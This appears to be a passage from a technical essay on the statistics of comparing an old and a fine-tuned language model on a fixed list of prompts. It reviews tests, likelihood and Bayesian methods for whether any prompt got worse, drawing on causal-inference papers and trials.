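Chen and colleagues prove that some tests do better than chance once each model receives at least two prompts. They pick a suspected list and reject only on results that this list can produce. For example, a list might have four prompts, one worsened and three improved, with two going to each model. The result is (1, 0) if the worsened prompt goes to the new model and (2, 1) if it goes to the old model, each with probability one half.

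Unfortunately, lists that satisfy the condition can produce these results too. Two improved and two never acceptable prompts give (1, 0) in two thirds of splits, and two improved and two always acceptable prompts give (2, 1) in two thirds. To keep false alarms down to 5%, the developer can reject on either result only 7.5% of the time, by a further random draw, since two thirds of 7.5% is 5%. The power is then 7.5%, and no 5% test does better against this list. (The list is also an extreme one, because the fine-tune changed the result of every prompt on it.)

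### Every test fails somewhere

When n is even, every 5% test has power of at most 5% against at least one list that violates the same-sign condition. The proof compares two priors, or ways of drawing a list at random. One draws n prompts from the source that is half always acceptable and half never acceptable, and the other from the source that is half improved and half worsened. After a split, the data have the same distribution under both priors.

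Every list from the unchanged source satisfies the condition, so a 5% test rejects at most 5% of the time on each of them, and therefore on average. The data have the same distribution when the list comes from the reversed source, so the test also rejects at most 5% of the time on average there. But nearly all of those lists violate the condition. The only exceptions are lists where every prompt improved or every prompt got worse, which have a total probability of 1/2^(n−1). The test's average power over the violating lists is therefore at most about 5%, so its power can't be above that on all of them.

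The exceptions leave a little slack. With five prompts, the argument guarantees only that some violating list has power of at most 5.33%, and with 31 prompts the excess over 5% is less than a billionth of the 5%. For even n, Chen and colleagues remove the slack by keeping only some of the draws. If 1,000 prompts are split evenly, they keep the draws with an odd number of always acceptable prompts from the unchanged source, and those with an odd number of improved prompts from the reversed source. Both kinds of list always give an odd total number of passes, and the distributions still match exactly. Every list they keep from the reversed source contains both improved and worsened prompts. (The first version of the paper stated the 5% limit for all n. The version of August 2026 proves it for even n and gives the slightly weaker limit for odd n.)

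So no test has power approaching 100% against every violating list as the lists get longer. This could be tolerable if tests failed only on very unusual lists, such as those where the fine-tune reversed every result. Chen and colleagues therefore also ask how a test performs on lists near any list of interest.

### Power against similar lists

To define a neighbourhood, they start from a list that violates the condition and imagine a source with the same proportions of the four types. They draw lists of n prompts from this source, keep those that contain both worsened and improved prompts, and average the test's power over them. When n is large, most of these lists have nearly the same proportions as the original. The average power is at most 2.51 times the level, or 12.6% for a 5% test.

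The reason is that every source with both worsened and improved prompts has a twin with the same pass rates and at most one of the two kinds. Lists from the twin satisfy the condition, so the test rejects on at most 5% of all draws from it, and hence on at most 5% of all draws from the original source. At best, all of these rejections fall on lists that violate the condition. The average power over those lists is therefore at most 5% divided by their share of all draws. If v is the smaller of W/n and I/n, this gives

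average power ≤ level / [1 − 2(1 − v)^n + (1 − 2v)^n].

The limit is loosest when the list has just one worsened and one improved prompt. Only about 40% of draws then contain both kinds, and 5% divided by 0.4 is 12.5%. It gets tighter as the violation gets larger, and also as the list gets longer. If at least 5% of prompts got worse and at least 5% improved, the formula gives these limits for a 5% test:

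| Prompts on the list | Worsened and improved prompts, at least | Highest possible average power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 of each | 12.4% |
| 40 | 2 of each | 6.6% |
| 100 | 5 of each | 5.06% |
| 200 | 10 of each | 5.00% |

The same reasoning applies to the no-harm claim, as long as at least as many prompts improved as got worse. The twin source then has no worsened prompts, so a 5% test of the no-harm claim also rejects on at most 5% of all draws. Suppose the fine-tune in the running example broke one prompt and repaired 101. About 63% of draws from a source with these proportions contain a worsened prompt, so the test's average power on those draws is at most 5% / 0.63, or 7.9%. If the fine-tune broke 100 prompts and repaired 200, practically every draw contains a worsened prompt, and the limit is 5%, the same power as ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

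### All the lists of thirty prompts

An average can hide a test that works well against one particular list, so Chen and colleagues examined individual lists of 30 prompts, with 15 going to each model. For each of the 4,495 combinations of the four counts that include both worsened and improved prompts, they used linear programming to find the 5% test with the greatest power against that combination.

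Each of the 4,495 combinations has a test with power above 5%, but only 53 have one with power above 15%. Power is highest, at 31%, with 18 worsened and 12 improved prompts or, by symmetry, 12 worsened and 18 improved. So even if a fine-tune reverses the result of every prompt, and the developer has guessed exactly how many worsened and how many improved, the test fails to detect the worsening more than two times in three.

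The guess about how many prompts worsened and improved has to be exact. The test designed for 18 worsened and 12 improved prompts never rejects if the numbers are 17 and 13. Each model receives 15 prompts. If the new model receives m of the 12 improved prompts, it also receives 15 − m worsened ones, leaving m + 3 worsened prompts for the old model. The new model then passes m prompts and the old model passes m + 3. The difference is three in every split, so the test can be designed to reject only when the difference is three. With 17 worsened and 13 improved prompts, the difference is always two. Unchanged prompts make the difference vary between splits, and a real fine-tune probably leaves most prompts unchanged.

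When power is averaged over similar lists, only 18 of the 4,495 tests exceed 5%, and the highest is 5.67%. A developer who worried about 18 worsened prompts would probably worry about 17 too.

A developer could instead insist on an unbiased test, meaning one whose power is never below its level, so that it does at least as well as chance everywhere. Chen and colleagues construct one for lists split evenly, with at least two prompts per model. Two results prove the same-sign condition. If every prompt sent to the new model passes and every prompt sent to the old model fails, no prompt on the list can have got worse. If the reverse happens, none can have improved. The test never rejects on these two results, which allows it to reject slightly more than 5% of the time on another result.

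This advantage disappears as the list grows. An unbiased test has at least 5% power against every violating list. Its average power over similar lists is barely above 5%, so its power can't be far above 5% on any of them. If at least 5% of prompts got worse and at least 5% improved, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a maximum power of 6.5% with 200 prompts and 5.02% with 300.

### Why a longer list makes it harder

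The test becomes less powerful as the fixed list gets longer, whereas a larger sample usually makes a test more powerful. Chen and colleagues' intuition is that a long fixed list behaves more and more like an unlimited source, for which the same-sign condition cannot be tested.

Their approximation for long lists makes this more concrete. The pair of counts behaves almost like a single draw from a two-dimensional normal distribution, rounded to whole numbers. The centre of this distribution and its spread along each axis depend only on how many prompts each model would pass. The mix of types affects only the correlation. In the running example the correlation is −0.67 or +0.17, and it would be practically the same for a list of 10,000 prompts in the same proportions. The longer list gives better estimates of the two pass rates, but the developer still has one dot from which to judge a correlation.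 Short lists carry some extra information in whole-number patterns, such as the constant difference of three, and these fade as the list grows. (Chen and colleagues reach similarly discouraging conclusions about Bayesian methods and about estimating the four counts.)

### What should count as the data?

Chen and colleagues keep the textbook definition of identification and conclude that it is a poor guide to what anyone can learn from a fixed list. Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, object to the definition itself because, on a fixed list, it counts far too much as identified.

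In the table of ten, the old model passes prompt 3, the question about household cleaners, and the new model fails it. To recover the old model's result, we score the prompt 2 points if it goes to the old model and passes, and 0 otherwise. It goes to the old model in half of all splits, so it averages 1 point, the correct value for a pass. The same calculation for the new model gives an average of 0, the correct value for a fail. Both results can therefore be calculated from the distribution of the data over all splits. By the textbook definition, this identifies the type of prompt 3, and of every other prompt on the list. The assignment doesn't have to be fair, as long as each prompt has some chance of going to either model. Kline and Masten remark that there would then be no fundamental problem of causal inference.

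The calculation works only by averaging over splits that send prompt 3 to the old model and splits that send it to the new one, but a developer running a split comparison never has both. With an unlimited source of prompts, the textbook definition instead averages over different prompts, each sent to one model, which is data a developer can collect. Kline and Masten's example also requires a record of which prompt is which, whereas Chen and colleagues' proof requires only the two counts.

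Kline and Masten propose defining the data as the table of results the researcher actually has. A quantity is then identified only if a single value of it is compatible with that table and the researcher's assumptions. Basse and Bojinov had earlier set up the problem for finite populations in much the same way, treating the observed results and assignments as what the researcher knows.

On this definition, we can learn even less from a split comparison about a fixed list than about an unlimited source. Suppose the new model passes 450 of its 500 prompts and the old model 400 of its 500. A worsened prompt must be among the new model's 50 failures or the old model's 400 passes, so W could be anything from 0 to 450. Random assignment doesn't narrow the range, because a fair split can still happen to send most of the easy prompts to one model. Kline and Masten prove this for the average effect,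 which in this example could be anywhere from −45 to +55 points.

They address this for the average effect by asking how closely the two groups are likely to match. For every way of filling in the missing results, they calculate the probability that a random split would balance the groups to a given degree. They then use the smallest of these probabilities to build an interval for the average effect. In an example with ten units, they conclude that there was at least a 65% chance of a split balanced enough to show that the average effect isn't negative. Having more units makes good balance more likely, so the interval shrinks.

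Balancing the two groups doesn't settle how many prompts got worse. If the groups matched perfectly, the average effect would be exactly +10 points, but W could still be anything from 0 to 100, the same range as for an unlimited source. If we don't assume a perfect match, W could be zero whatever result the split produces, since the new model's failures may all be prompts the old model would also have failed, and the old model's passes may all be prompts the new model would also have passed. W has to be zero only if the new model passes every prompt it receives and the old model fails every prompt it receives.

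## Can likelihood or Bayesian methods find what the tests miss?

A 5% test of the same-sign condition must keep false alarms rare on every list that satisfies the condition, which leaves it with very little power. A developer could drop that requirement and find the maximum-likelihood estimate, the mix of types under which the observed counts are most probable. Copas derived the likelihood formula in 1973 for experiments in which the units are fixed and only their assignment is random. Christy and Kowalski argue in *Counting Defiers* that this likelihood can provide evidence that some units got worse, even when the average effect is positive.

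### Counting the splits that fit

One of their examples has six units. Suppose six prompts are split evenly between the two models, and the new model passes two of its prompts and the old model passes one. If those rates held for all six, the new model would pass four prompts and the old model two. Three mixes have those totals, with zero, one or two worsened prompts. There are 20 ways to choose the new model's three prompts, so the likelihood of a mix is the number of those ways that would give the observed counts, divided by 20.

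In the mix without worsened prompts, two prompts are always acceptable, two are improved, and two are never acceptable. The old model can pass only the always acceptable prompts. It passed one, so the other always acceptable prompt must have gone to the new model. The new model also passed a second prompt, which must be an improved one, and the one prompt it failed must be never acceptable. Each model therefore received one prompt of each type, which can happen in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways.

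In the mix with two worsened prompts, the other four improved. The new model's two passes must come from improved prompts, and its failure must come from a worsened one. There are six ways to choose two of the four improved prompts and two ways to choose one of the two worsened prompts, which makes 12 combinations.

| Always acceptable | Improved | Worsened | Never acceptable | Splits that fit | Likelihood |
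|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 of 20 | 60% |

The mix with two worsened prompts has the highest likelihood, and Christy and Kowalski searched all the other mixes of six without finding a better one. If the prompts were random draws from an unlimited source, sources with these three sets of proportions would all have the same likelihood. (The percentages don't have to add up to 100%, because each is the probability of the data under a different mix.)

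For longer lists, we have to add up several ways of reaching the same counts. Suppose that i of the always acceptable prompts went to the new model. Its other Y₁ − i passes must be improved prompts. The old model received the remaining P − i always acceptable prompts, so its other passes must be worsened prompts, and whatever worsened prompts are left over went to the new model. Never acceptable prompts fill the new model's remaining places. If C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N, the likelihood is

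Σᵢ C(P, i) × C(I, Y₁ − i) × C(W, P + W − Y₀ − i) × C(F, n₁ − Y₁ + Y₀ + i − P − W) / C(n, n₁),

where the sum runs over every possible value of i. In the table, only the middle mix has two terms in the sum, worth three splits each, because its single always acceptable prompt could have gone to either model.

Mixes with fewer types tend to score well in this calculation because prompts of the same type are interchangeable, so a mix with two types can often produce the same counts in more ways than a mix with three. Christy and Kowalski describe a trade-off between having few types and dividing each type evenly between the two groups.

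### The vitamin C trial

An earlier version of their paper applied the method to a trial by Zabet and colleagues (2016), who gave high doses of vitamin C to patients with sepsis. After 28 days, 12 of the 14 treated patients were alive, compared with 5 of the 14 in the control group. The most likely mix has 21 patients whom the treatment would save, 7 whom it would kill, and nobody unaffected. That is a net gain of 14 survivors out of 28 patients, which matches the measured 50-percentage-point increase in survival.

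| Saved | Killed | Survive either way | Die either way | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 15.3% |
| 18 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 14.5% |
| 14 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 12.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 11 | 0.8% |

The third row is the best mix that satisfies the same-sign condition. Dividing 15.3% by 12.9% gives a likelihood ratio of 1.19, which Christy and Kowalski read as evidence that the treatment harmed some patients.

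This is very weak evidence. Someone who thought the first and third mixes equally probable before the trial should afterwards give the harmful one a probability of 54%. Getting from 50% to 95% takes a ratio of 19, or about 17 independent pieces of evidence as strong as this one. The ratio can never favour the same-sign condition, because it compares the best of all mixes with the best of those that satisfy the condition, so it is never below 1. The low likelihood of the last row shows that the trial is much stronger evidence that vitamin C had an effect than that it killed anyone.

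Christy and Kowalski also imagined a trial with the same 50-point gain in which only 7 of 14 treated patients and none of the controls survived. The most likely mix then has no patients harmed by the treatment. This makes sense because vitamin C can only harm patients who would have survived without it, and no control patient survived. But the estimate can also switch between no harm and a lot of harm when both are possible.

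A later version drops the vitamin C trial and uses two larger experiments. In one, Tappin and colleagues (2015) offered pregnant smokers payments to quit. Of the 306 offered payments, 69 quit, compared with 26 of the 306 given usual care. The most likely number for whom the offer backfired is zero. In the other, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked online respondents about becoming organ donors. 50 of 61 agreed to donate when they had to opt out, compared with 23 of 54 when they had to opt in. The most likely number for whom the opt-out rule backfired is 21 of 115, or 18%. This version also reports how uncertain these estimates are, and its abstract calls the evidence "weak".

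### Why the most likely mix is at one end of the range

The pass rates of a split comparison limit the share of worsened prompts to a range. The estimate of zero in the smoking experiment is the bottom of its range, and the estimate of 21 in the organ donor experiment is the top. Chen and colleagues prove that on long lists the maximum-likelihood estimate is nearly always at one end of the range, and that the pass rates alone determine which end.

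On a long list, the pass rates fix everything about the distribution of the two pass counts over all possible splits except their correlation. A strong correlation, positive or negative, concentrates the possible pairs of counts in a narrow band around their centre, which makes a pair near the centre more probable. The estimate is therefore the mix with the strongest correlation of either sign.

If the old pass rate is a and the new one is b, the correlation is zero when the worsened share is a × (1 − b) and gets stronger as the share moves away from that value. The correlation is therefore strongest at whichever end of the share's range is farther from a × (1 − b).

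| | Acceptable answers rise from 80% to 90% | Acceptable answers rise from 40% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Possible share of worsened prompts | 0 to 10% | 0 to 10% |
| Share with zero correlation | 8% | 4% |
| Correlation if no prompt got worse | −0.67 | −0.27 |
| Correlation if 10% got worse | +0.17 | +0.41 |
| Maximum-likelihood estimate | 0% | 10% |

A developer whose pass rate rose from 80% to 90% would therefore report that no prompt got worse, even if the fine-tune broke 100 prompts in 1,000. In this case, zero worsened prompts is about 1.3 times as likely as 100. A developer whose pass rate rose from 40% to 90% would report that 100 prompts in 1,000 got worse, even if the fine-tune broke none. Here, 100 is only about 1.05 times as likely as zero. Both ratios stay practically the same for 10,000 or 100,000 prompts in the same proportions.

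The theorem applies to a sequence of longer and longer lists in which the shares of the four types approach fixed values and neither model's share of the prompts shrinks towards zero. The limiting pass rates must lie strictly between 0 and 100%. Neither may equal 50%, and they may not equal each other or add up to 100%. If these conditions hold and the pass rate rises, the estimated share of worsened prompts approaches zero when both rates are on the same side of 50%, and the top of the range when the old rate is below 50% and the new one above. Copas had already argued that the estimate should land at one end of the range, by treating the normal approximation for long lists as exact. Chen and colleagues prove that it does and identify which end.

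Any gain of more than 50 points takes the pass rate from below 50% to above it, so a large enough improvement always produces an estimate that some prompts got worse. The estimate can also jump. If the new model passes 90% of prompts, lowering the old model's pass rate from 51% to 49% raises the estimated share of worsened prompts from zero to 10%. With 500 prompts per model, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

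Christy and Kowalski found the same pattern by computer for every even sample size up to 200, and concede that it may seem "disconcerting". In one of their examples, a sample of 50 contains 18 always-takers, 22 compliers, 8 defiers and 2 never-takers. Its most probable result is 20 successes out of 25 in the treated group and 13 out of 25 in the control group, and the estimate from that result has no defiers.

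The pattern is particularly unhelpful for safety fine-tunes. The model is likely to go from failing most jailbreak prompts to passing most of them, so the estimate will include many worsened prompts. The pass rate on ordinary requests will probably be high both before and after fine-tuning, so the estimate will include no worsened prompts there, even though one would expect new refusals on those requests.

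### What a Bayesian analysis adds

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which gives every mix a probability before the data come in. It multiplies each probability by the mix's likelihood and rescales the products to add up to 1. The result is the posterior, which gives a probability for every mix rather than one best guess.

The method suits finite populations well. In *Model-free causal inference of binary experimental data* (2017), Ding and Miratrix base both likelihood and Bayesian analyses on the random assignment alone. They first assume monotonicity, then relax it in a sensitivity analysis that shows how the conclusions change with the association between the two potential outcomes. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (2015) also combines a Bayesian method with a sensitivity analysis, treating the unseen results as missing data and estimating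 the average effect. Such an analysis can show how much the number of worsened prompts affects the precision of the estimated average, but it doesn't estimate that number.

Christy and Kowalski do estimate it, using a uniform prior that makes every mix equally probable. For each experiment, they report the smallest set of mixes with at least 95% of the posterior probability, and the range of defiers in that set. They also report the posterior mean, which minimizes expected squared error.

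| | Paying smokers to quit | Opt-out organ donation |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment | 612 | 115 |
| Range implied by the two success rates | 0 to 52 defiers | 0 to 21 defiers |
| Maximum-likelihood estimate | 0 | 21 |
| Range in the 95% set | 0 to 71 | 0 to 34 |
| Posterior mean | 26.9 | 11.1 |

The posterior means are very close to the midpoints of the implied ranges, 26 and 10.5. With the same prior and likelihood, the estimate is at one end of the range if one wants the single most probable mix, and near the middle if one wants the smallest expected error. The posterior mean depends almost entirely on the two success rates.

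The probability of the no-harm claim also changes little. In the six-prompt example, 28 of the 84 possible mixes have no worsened prompts, so the uniform prior gives the claim a probability of 33.3%. After the split in which the new model passes two of three prompts and the old model passes one of three, the probability rises to 34.6%, even though the most likely single mix has two worsened prompts.

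With 1,000 prompts, the contrast is reversed. The uniform prior gives a 99.7% probability that at least one prompt got worse, because so few of the possible mixes have no worsened prompts. If the pass rates in the split are 80% and 90%, the posterior probability is still about 99%, even though the maximum-likelihood estimate is that no prompt got worse. A developer who cited that estimate to support the no-harm claim would be relying on a method whose own assumptions make the claim very improbable.

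### Beliefs that the data cannot change

A developer could choose a different prior, but Chen and colleagues show that with some priors, the data never change the probability that the same-sign condition holds. The smallest example has two prompts, one for each model. Suppose the prior gives a 50% probability to one improved and one worsened prompt, 25% to two always acceptable prompts, and 25% to two never acceptable prompts. If both models pass, the never acceptable pair is ruled out. The always acceptable pair was certain to give this result, while the improved and worsened pair had a 50% chance of giving it. Multiplying by the prior gives 25% for each, so the probability that the condition fails is still 50%. The same happens if both models fail, and this prior gives zero probability to one model passing and the other failing.

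For every even number of prompts, Chen and colleagues construct such a prior for any starting probability strictly between 0 and 1. Every method of classifying lists as satisfying or violating the condition is therefore wrong at least half the time on some list, so no method has a better worst case than a coin flip. For odd numbers of prompts, the worst-case error is below one half by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the list grows. Maximum likelihood can do worse than a coin flip. With two prompts, it always picks a mix in which both are of the same type, so it is always wrong when one improved and the other got worse.

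Christy and Kowalski reply that priors of this kind are strange and rare. For six units, the constructed priors give positive probability to at most 7 of the 84 mixes. These priors also rule out any result with an odd total number of successes, including the one in their own example. Christy and Kowalski prove that the priors under which data never change the probability of the condition have measure zero among all priors, so a prior drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost certainly not be one of them. They conclude that most Bayesians will learn something.

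This is correct, but the amount they learn can be negligible. Suppose a developer believes that 1,000 prompts are equally likely to have come from either of two sources. In the first, 80% of prompts are always acceptable, 10% are improved and 10% are never acceptable. In the second, 75% are always acceptable, 15% are improved, 5% are worsened and 5% are never acceptable. This belief is ordinary, and it gives every mix some probability. But both sources have pass rates of 80% before the fine-tune and 90% after, so each result is as probable under one source as under the other, and the developer stays at 50% for each. A list of 1,000 prompts from the second source almost always contains both worsened and improved prompts, so the developer's opinion of the same-sign condition also stays very close to 50%. It does change, so this prior isn't one of the rare ones that prevent any update, but the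 change is far too small to matter.

### Estimating the size of the violation

Perhaps a developer could settle for a rough estimate. Chen and colleagues measure the size of a violation by the smaller of the worsened and improved shares, which lies between 0 and one half. Someone who ignores the data and always guesses one quarter is never off by more than a quarter, so their squared error is at most 1/16. For any other method, the mean squared error on the worst list is at least

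(1/16) × (1 − 1/√n)².

With 1,000 prompts, that error is 94% of the error from always guessing one quarter. In the limit of long lists, the worst-case error of maximum likelihood is at least four times that of always guessing one quarter, because the estimate can be at one end of the range when the truth is at the other.

These are worst cases, and a developer with pass rates of 80% and 90% can do better. The worsened share is then at most 10%, so a guess of 5% is off by at most five points. That precision comes from the two pass rates, not from the shape of the likelihood within the range. For all four shares together, Chen and colleagues show that no method has a much better worst case on a long list than guessing the midpoint of the range.

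The case for maximum likelihood is strongest when a decision-maker accepts the uniform prior and cares only about naming the exact mix. Christy and Kowalski prove that no rule does better under those conditions. With 200 units, it is right 1.79 times as often as picking at random from the range, and 1.56 times as often as assuming monotonicity. But it is still right less than 1% of the time on average, because it names one mix for each result, and there are 1,373,301 possible mixes of 200 units and only 10,201 possible results. A developer would also rarely need the exact mix. An estimate of 99 worsened prompts would be excellent if there were 100, but this criterion counts it as a complete failure.

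The likelihood can also be informative for very short lists, because the number of ways to divide a few units differs noticeably from one mix to another. In the example with six prompts, the mix with two worsened prompts is 1.5 times as likely as the one with none. This could matter for a handful of expensive trials that nobody can repeat, provided that the claim is only about those trials. The advantage shrinks quickly when the claim covers more units. Christy and Kowalski calculate the ratio when the six are a random half of a group of twelve and the question is whether the whole group contains defiers. With the same proportions and results, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.04.

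## What can a split comparison still establish?

Developers often have data beyond the two pass rates, which may include graded scores, a record of what users did next, or a category for every prompt. This data mostly helps refute the no-harm claim or set a minimum on the number of worsened prompts. To confirm the claim, or come close, a developer needs a model that nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

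### Testing whether any prompt got worse

Suppose acceptable answers fell from 80% to 75%, with the old model passing 400 of its 500 prompts and the new model passing 375 of its 500. If the fine-tune changed nothing, every prompt would have scored the same under the other model. We would therefore know both results for every prompt, with 775 passing under both models and 225 failing under both. We can split these 1,000 prompts at random repeatedly and count how often the new model passes 375 or fewer. This happens in about 3.5% of splits, so the p-value for the hypothesis that nothing changed is 0.035.

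The no-harm claim is broader than this hypothesis because it also allows improvements. Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, prove that the same p-value is valid for the broader claim. If the fine-tune had improved some prompts and worsened none, the new model would tend to pass more of them than if nothing had changed, so a result as low as 375 would be even rarer. If the developer can reject "nothing changed" at the 5% level, they can therefore reject every other version of the no-harm claim too.

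*Beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and Miratrix, 2017), an early version of the paper, gives a small example of the mirror-image claim, that a treatment helped nobody. Eight treated units scored 1.13 points higher on average than eight untreated ones. The p-value is 0.040 if the treatment had no effect on anyone. It falls to 0.027 if the treatment harmed two units and did not affect the rest, and to 0.002 if it lowered everyone's score by one point.

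A rejection means that at least one prompt got worse, assuming only that the split was random and each prompt's results are fixed. Failing to reject means very little. With pass-or-fail results, the test detects only a fall in the pass rate, so when the rate rises from 80% to 90%, the p-value is practically 1 whether the fine-tune broke no prompts or 100.

### Graded scores

With graded scores, a rise in the share of answers at or below any given score refutes the no-harm claim, even if the average score rose. If all effects point the same way, as the same-sign condition requires, one model's share of answers at or below each score must be at least as large as the other's at every score, so the curves showing these shares cannot cross. Angrist and Imbens applied the same reasoning to years of schooling.

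Suppose the share of answers scoring 20 or less rises from 2% to 5% after the fine-tune, while the share scoring 60 or less falls from 40% to 25%. The two models' cumulative score curves then cross between 20 and 60. At least 3% of prompts got worse and at least 15% improved, so both the no-harm claim and the same-sign condition are false. Pass-or-fail grading can't show such a crossing because it has only one threshold at which the models can differ.

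A developer who uses a test based mainly on the average can still miss a crossing. Caughey and colleagues recommend Stephenson and Ghosh's statistic, which gives extra weight to extreme results. To look for harm, the developer would take every possible group of, say, ten answers and count the groups in which the worst answer came from the new model. In simulations with 120 units, tests based on the average had almost no power to detect individual effects in the opposite direction from the average effect, while the Stephenson test often found them. Groups of about ten worked well, but with much larger groups the test lost a lot of power when the researchers added a single outlier that the treatment didn't affect.

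Their most striking application is to school starting ages, using data on 104,000 children born in December or January. Children born by the end of December can start school a year before those born in January. December children started 0.667 years younger on average, but some waited a year and started older than January children who went on time. Barua and Lang had argued that this happens in American states. The two groups' starting-age curves cross, with January children over-represented among the very youngest starters and December children among the very oldest.

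The researchers tested the claim that being born in December made no child start later, treating month of birth as if it were random. A test on the difference in averages and the Wilcoxon test, a standard test based on ranks, both gave p-values of 1. The Stephenson test gave a p-value of almost zero and showed, with 90% confidence, that being born in December delayed at least one child by about a month or more. An evaluation could likewise find a large average gain and strong evidence that some prompts got worse.

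If the curves don't cross, the developer learns much less, because the two sets of scores can be identical even when 999 of 1,000 prompts got worse. A graded scale also counts a drop from 92 to 91 as a worsening, though the developer may not have meant the claim to cover such a small drop.

### How many prompts got worse?

The same reasoning can set a minimum on the number of worsened prompts. The developer tests the hypothesis that at most k prompts got worse, using the arrangement of those k prompts that best explains the data. Caughey and colleagues show that, for a large class of rank tests, these are the k lowest-scoring prompts among those given to the new model, and the old model would have done extremely well on them. If the new model's results are still too poor to attribute to chance, the developer can conclude that more than k prompts got worse.

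In the example with 400 and 375 passes, suppose that at most two prompts got worse. The case most favourable to this hypothesis is that both are among the new model's 125 failures and the old model would have passed them. The old model would then have passed 377 prompts in the new model's group, against 400 in its own. A random split produces a gap at least that large in the same direction about 4.7% of the time, so the developer can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. With three worsened prompts, the figure is 5.5%, which is too high to reject. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least three prompts got worse.

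That conclusion is weak, given that a five-point fall on the whole list would mean at least 50 prompts got worse. For pass-or-fail results, starting from the average is better. The lower 95% confidence limit for the fall is about 0.7 points, which requires at least seven worsened prompts.

These methods are more useful for graded outcomes. Tunca and Egeli (1996) measured the percentage of cells with gaps in their chromosomes in shoe workers exposed to the solvent benzene and in people who lived nearby. Caughey and colleagues reanalysed these data, matching 20 of the workers with 20 similar people from the other group. They concluded with 90% confidence that benzene would harm at least 15 of the 40, and that at least 9 would have five or more extra damaged cells per hundred. (Nobody had assigned the exposure at random, so this depends on the matching having made the groups comparable.)

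Chen and Li (2024), in *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects*, object that the worst case is more pessimistic than necessary. It assumes that every worsened prompt went to the new model, which is very unlikely under a random split. With an even split, this assumption also means the method can never show that more than half of the prompts got worse. In their example, 164 of 233 units were treated, and the original method found with 90% confidence that the treatment helped at least 88 units, or 38% of the total. The method assumed that all 88 were in the treated group, where they make up 54%. Since the two groups should be similar, about half of all the units probably benefited.

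Chen and Li turn this into a valid procedure by bounding the number of affected units in each group separately, with a stricter error rate for each, and adding the two bounds. Another of their methods accounts for how many affected units a random split is likely to put in the treated group.

The choice of test statistic can matter just as much, and the best choice depends on results nobody sees. A developer who tries several statistics and reports the most dramatic result will raise too many false alarms. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, avoid this by putting several statistics on a common scale, taking the largest, and working out how large that maximum would be by chance. In an experiment on teacher training, their combined test suggested that roughly half of the trained teachers benefited,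 whereas a poorly chosen single test suggested that only a small minority did.

Better statistics can tighten the bounds only up to a limit, because the scores in each group don't show how the two models' results are related within a prompt. Du and Li (2026), in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, largely settle where that limit is. They use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical gap between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves. They prove that, as the list of prompts grows, their bounds become at least as tight as the best possible bounds for someone who knows each model's full distribution of scores but not how the scores pair up.

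Du and Li give simple assumptions for one version of the result. The score distributions must converge as the list grows, and they must have no gaps between their lowest and highest scores. Pass-or-fail results violate the second assumption because no scores fall between 0 and 1. The method breaks ties at random so that the chance distribution of the statistic is known in advance.

Du and Li also show that their bounds are the classical bounds with an allowance for chance. With 500 prompts per model and 95% confidence, their large-sample formula gives an allowance of about 8.6 percentage points. If the share of answers scoring 20 or less rises from 2% to 5%, and no other threshold shows a larger rise, the developer can't prove harm this way with 1,000 prompts and would need more than 8,000.

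Most of that loss of power comes from covering every threshold at once. A developer who had decided beforehand to look at scores of 20 or less would compare 25 such answers from the new model with 10 from the old one, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.008. Choosing a threshold in advance seems well worth doing for a safety evaluation, where the worst answers matter most.

Reversing the scores also gives upper limits on the number of worsened prompts. These can't be lower than the classical upper limit either, so a developer whose pass rate rose from 80% to 90% still can't rule out that one prompt in ten got worse.

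### What happens after the answer

Economists who use instrumental variables also observe a later outcome, which is what they want to study. In the draft example, they see each man's lottery number, whether he served, and what he earned afterwards. Kitagawa (2015), in *A Test for Instrument Validity*, uses such outcomes to test monotonicity together with the assumptions that the instrument is as good as random and that it affects the later outcome only through the treatment.

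For a language model, the instrument is which model receives the prompt, and the treatment is getting an acceptable answer. The later outcome could be whether the user has to ask a follow-up question. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answer, follow-up question | 30% | 27% |
| Acceptable answer, no follow-up question | 50% | 63% |
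| Unacceptable answer | 20% | 10% |

If no prompt got worse, every prompt that passes under the old model also passes under the new one. If the model affects follow-up questions only through whether the answer is acceptable, those prompts also lead to the same user behaviour as before. The share in the first row should therefore be at least 30%. A fall to 27% means that at least one of these assumptions is false, even though the pass rate rose from 80% to 90%. Under the same assumptions, unacceptable answers followed by any particular user behaviour cannot become more common.

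Kitagawa shows that conditions of this kind are the strongest testable implication of the assumptions, so a developer whose data satisfy them all has no further way to test those assumptions, and still hasn't confirmed that no prompt got worse. Huber and Mellace derive related tests from averages. In the table, the assumptions imply that always acceptable prompts supply all of the old model's acceptable answers and eight ninths of the new model's. If the new model's acceptable answers are ranked by later outcome, the average outcome for these prompts must lie between the average for the lowest eight ninths and the average for the highest eight ninths. A similar argument for prompts that are never acceptable brings the total to four inequalities.

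The assumption that the model affects the outcome only through whether its answers pass or fail is questionable, because two acceptable answers can differ in length, clarity and tone, and users react to all of these. The new model may get fewer follow-up questions because its acceptable answers are clearer. That would produce the same fall from 30% to 27% even if no prompt got worse.

Most evaluations have no later outcome, because a grader marks the text and nobody acts on it. Live traffic provides outcomes, but they come from real users whose reactions depend on the details of the answer. An agent evaluation might grade a plan and then check whether a program built from it works, but the program depends on much more about the plan than whether it passed. A rejection in any of these settings would mean that at least one assumption is wrong, and the developer would have reason to suspect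 another assumption before the no-harm claim.

### Sorting prompts into categories

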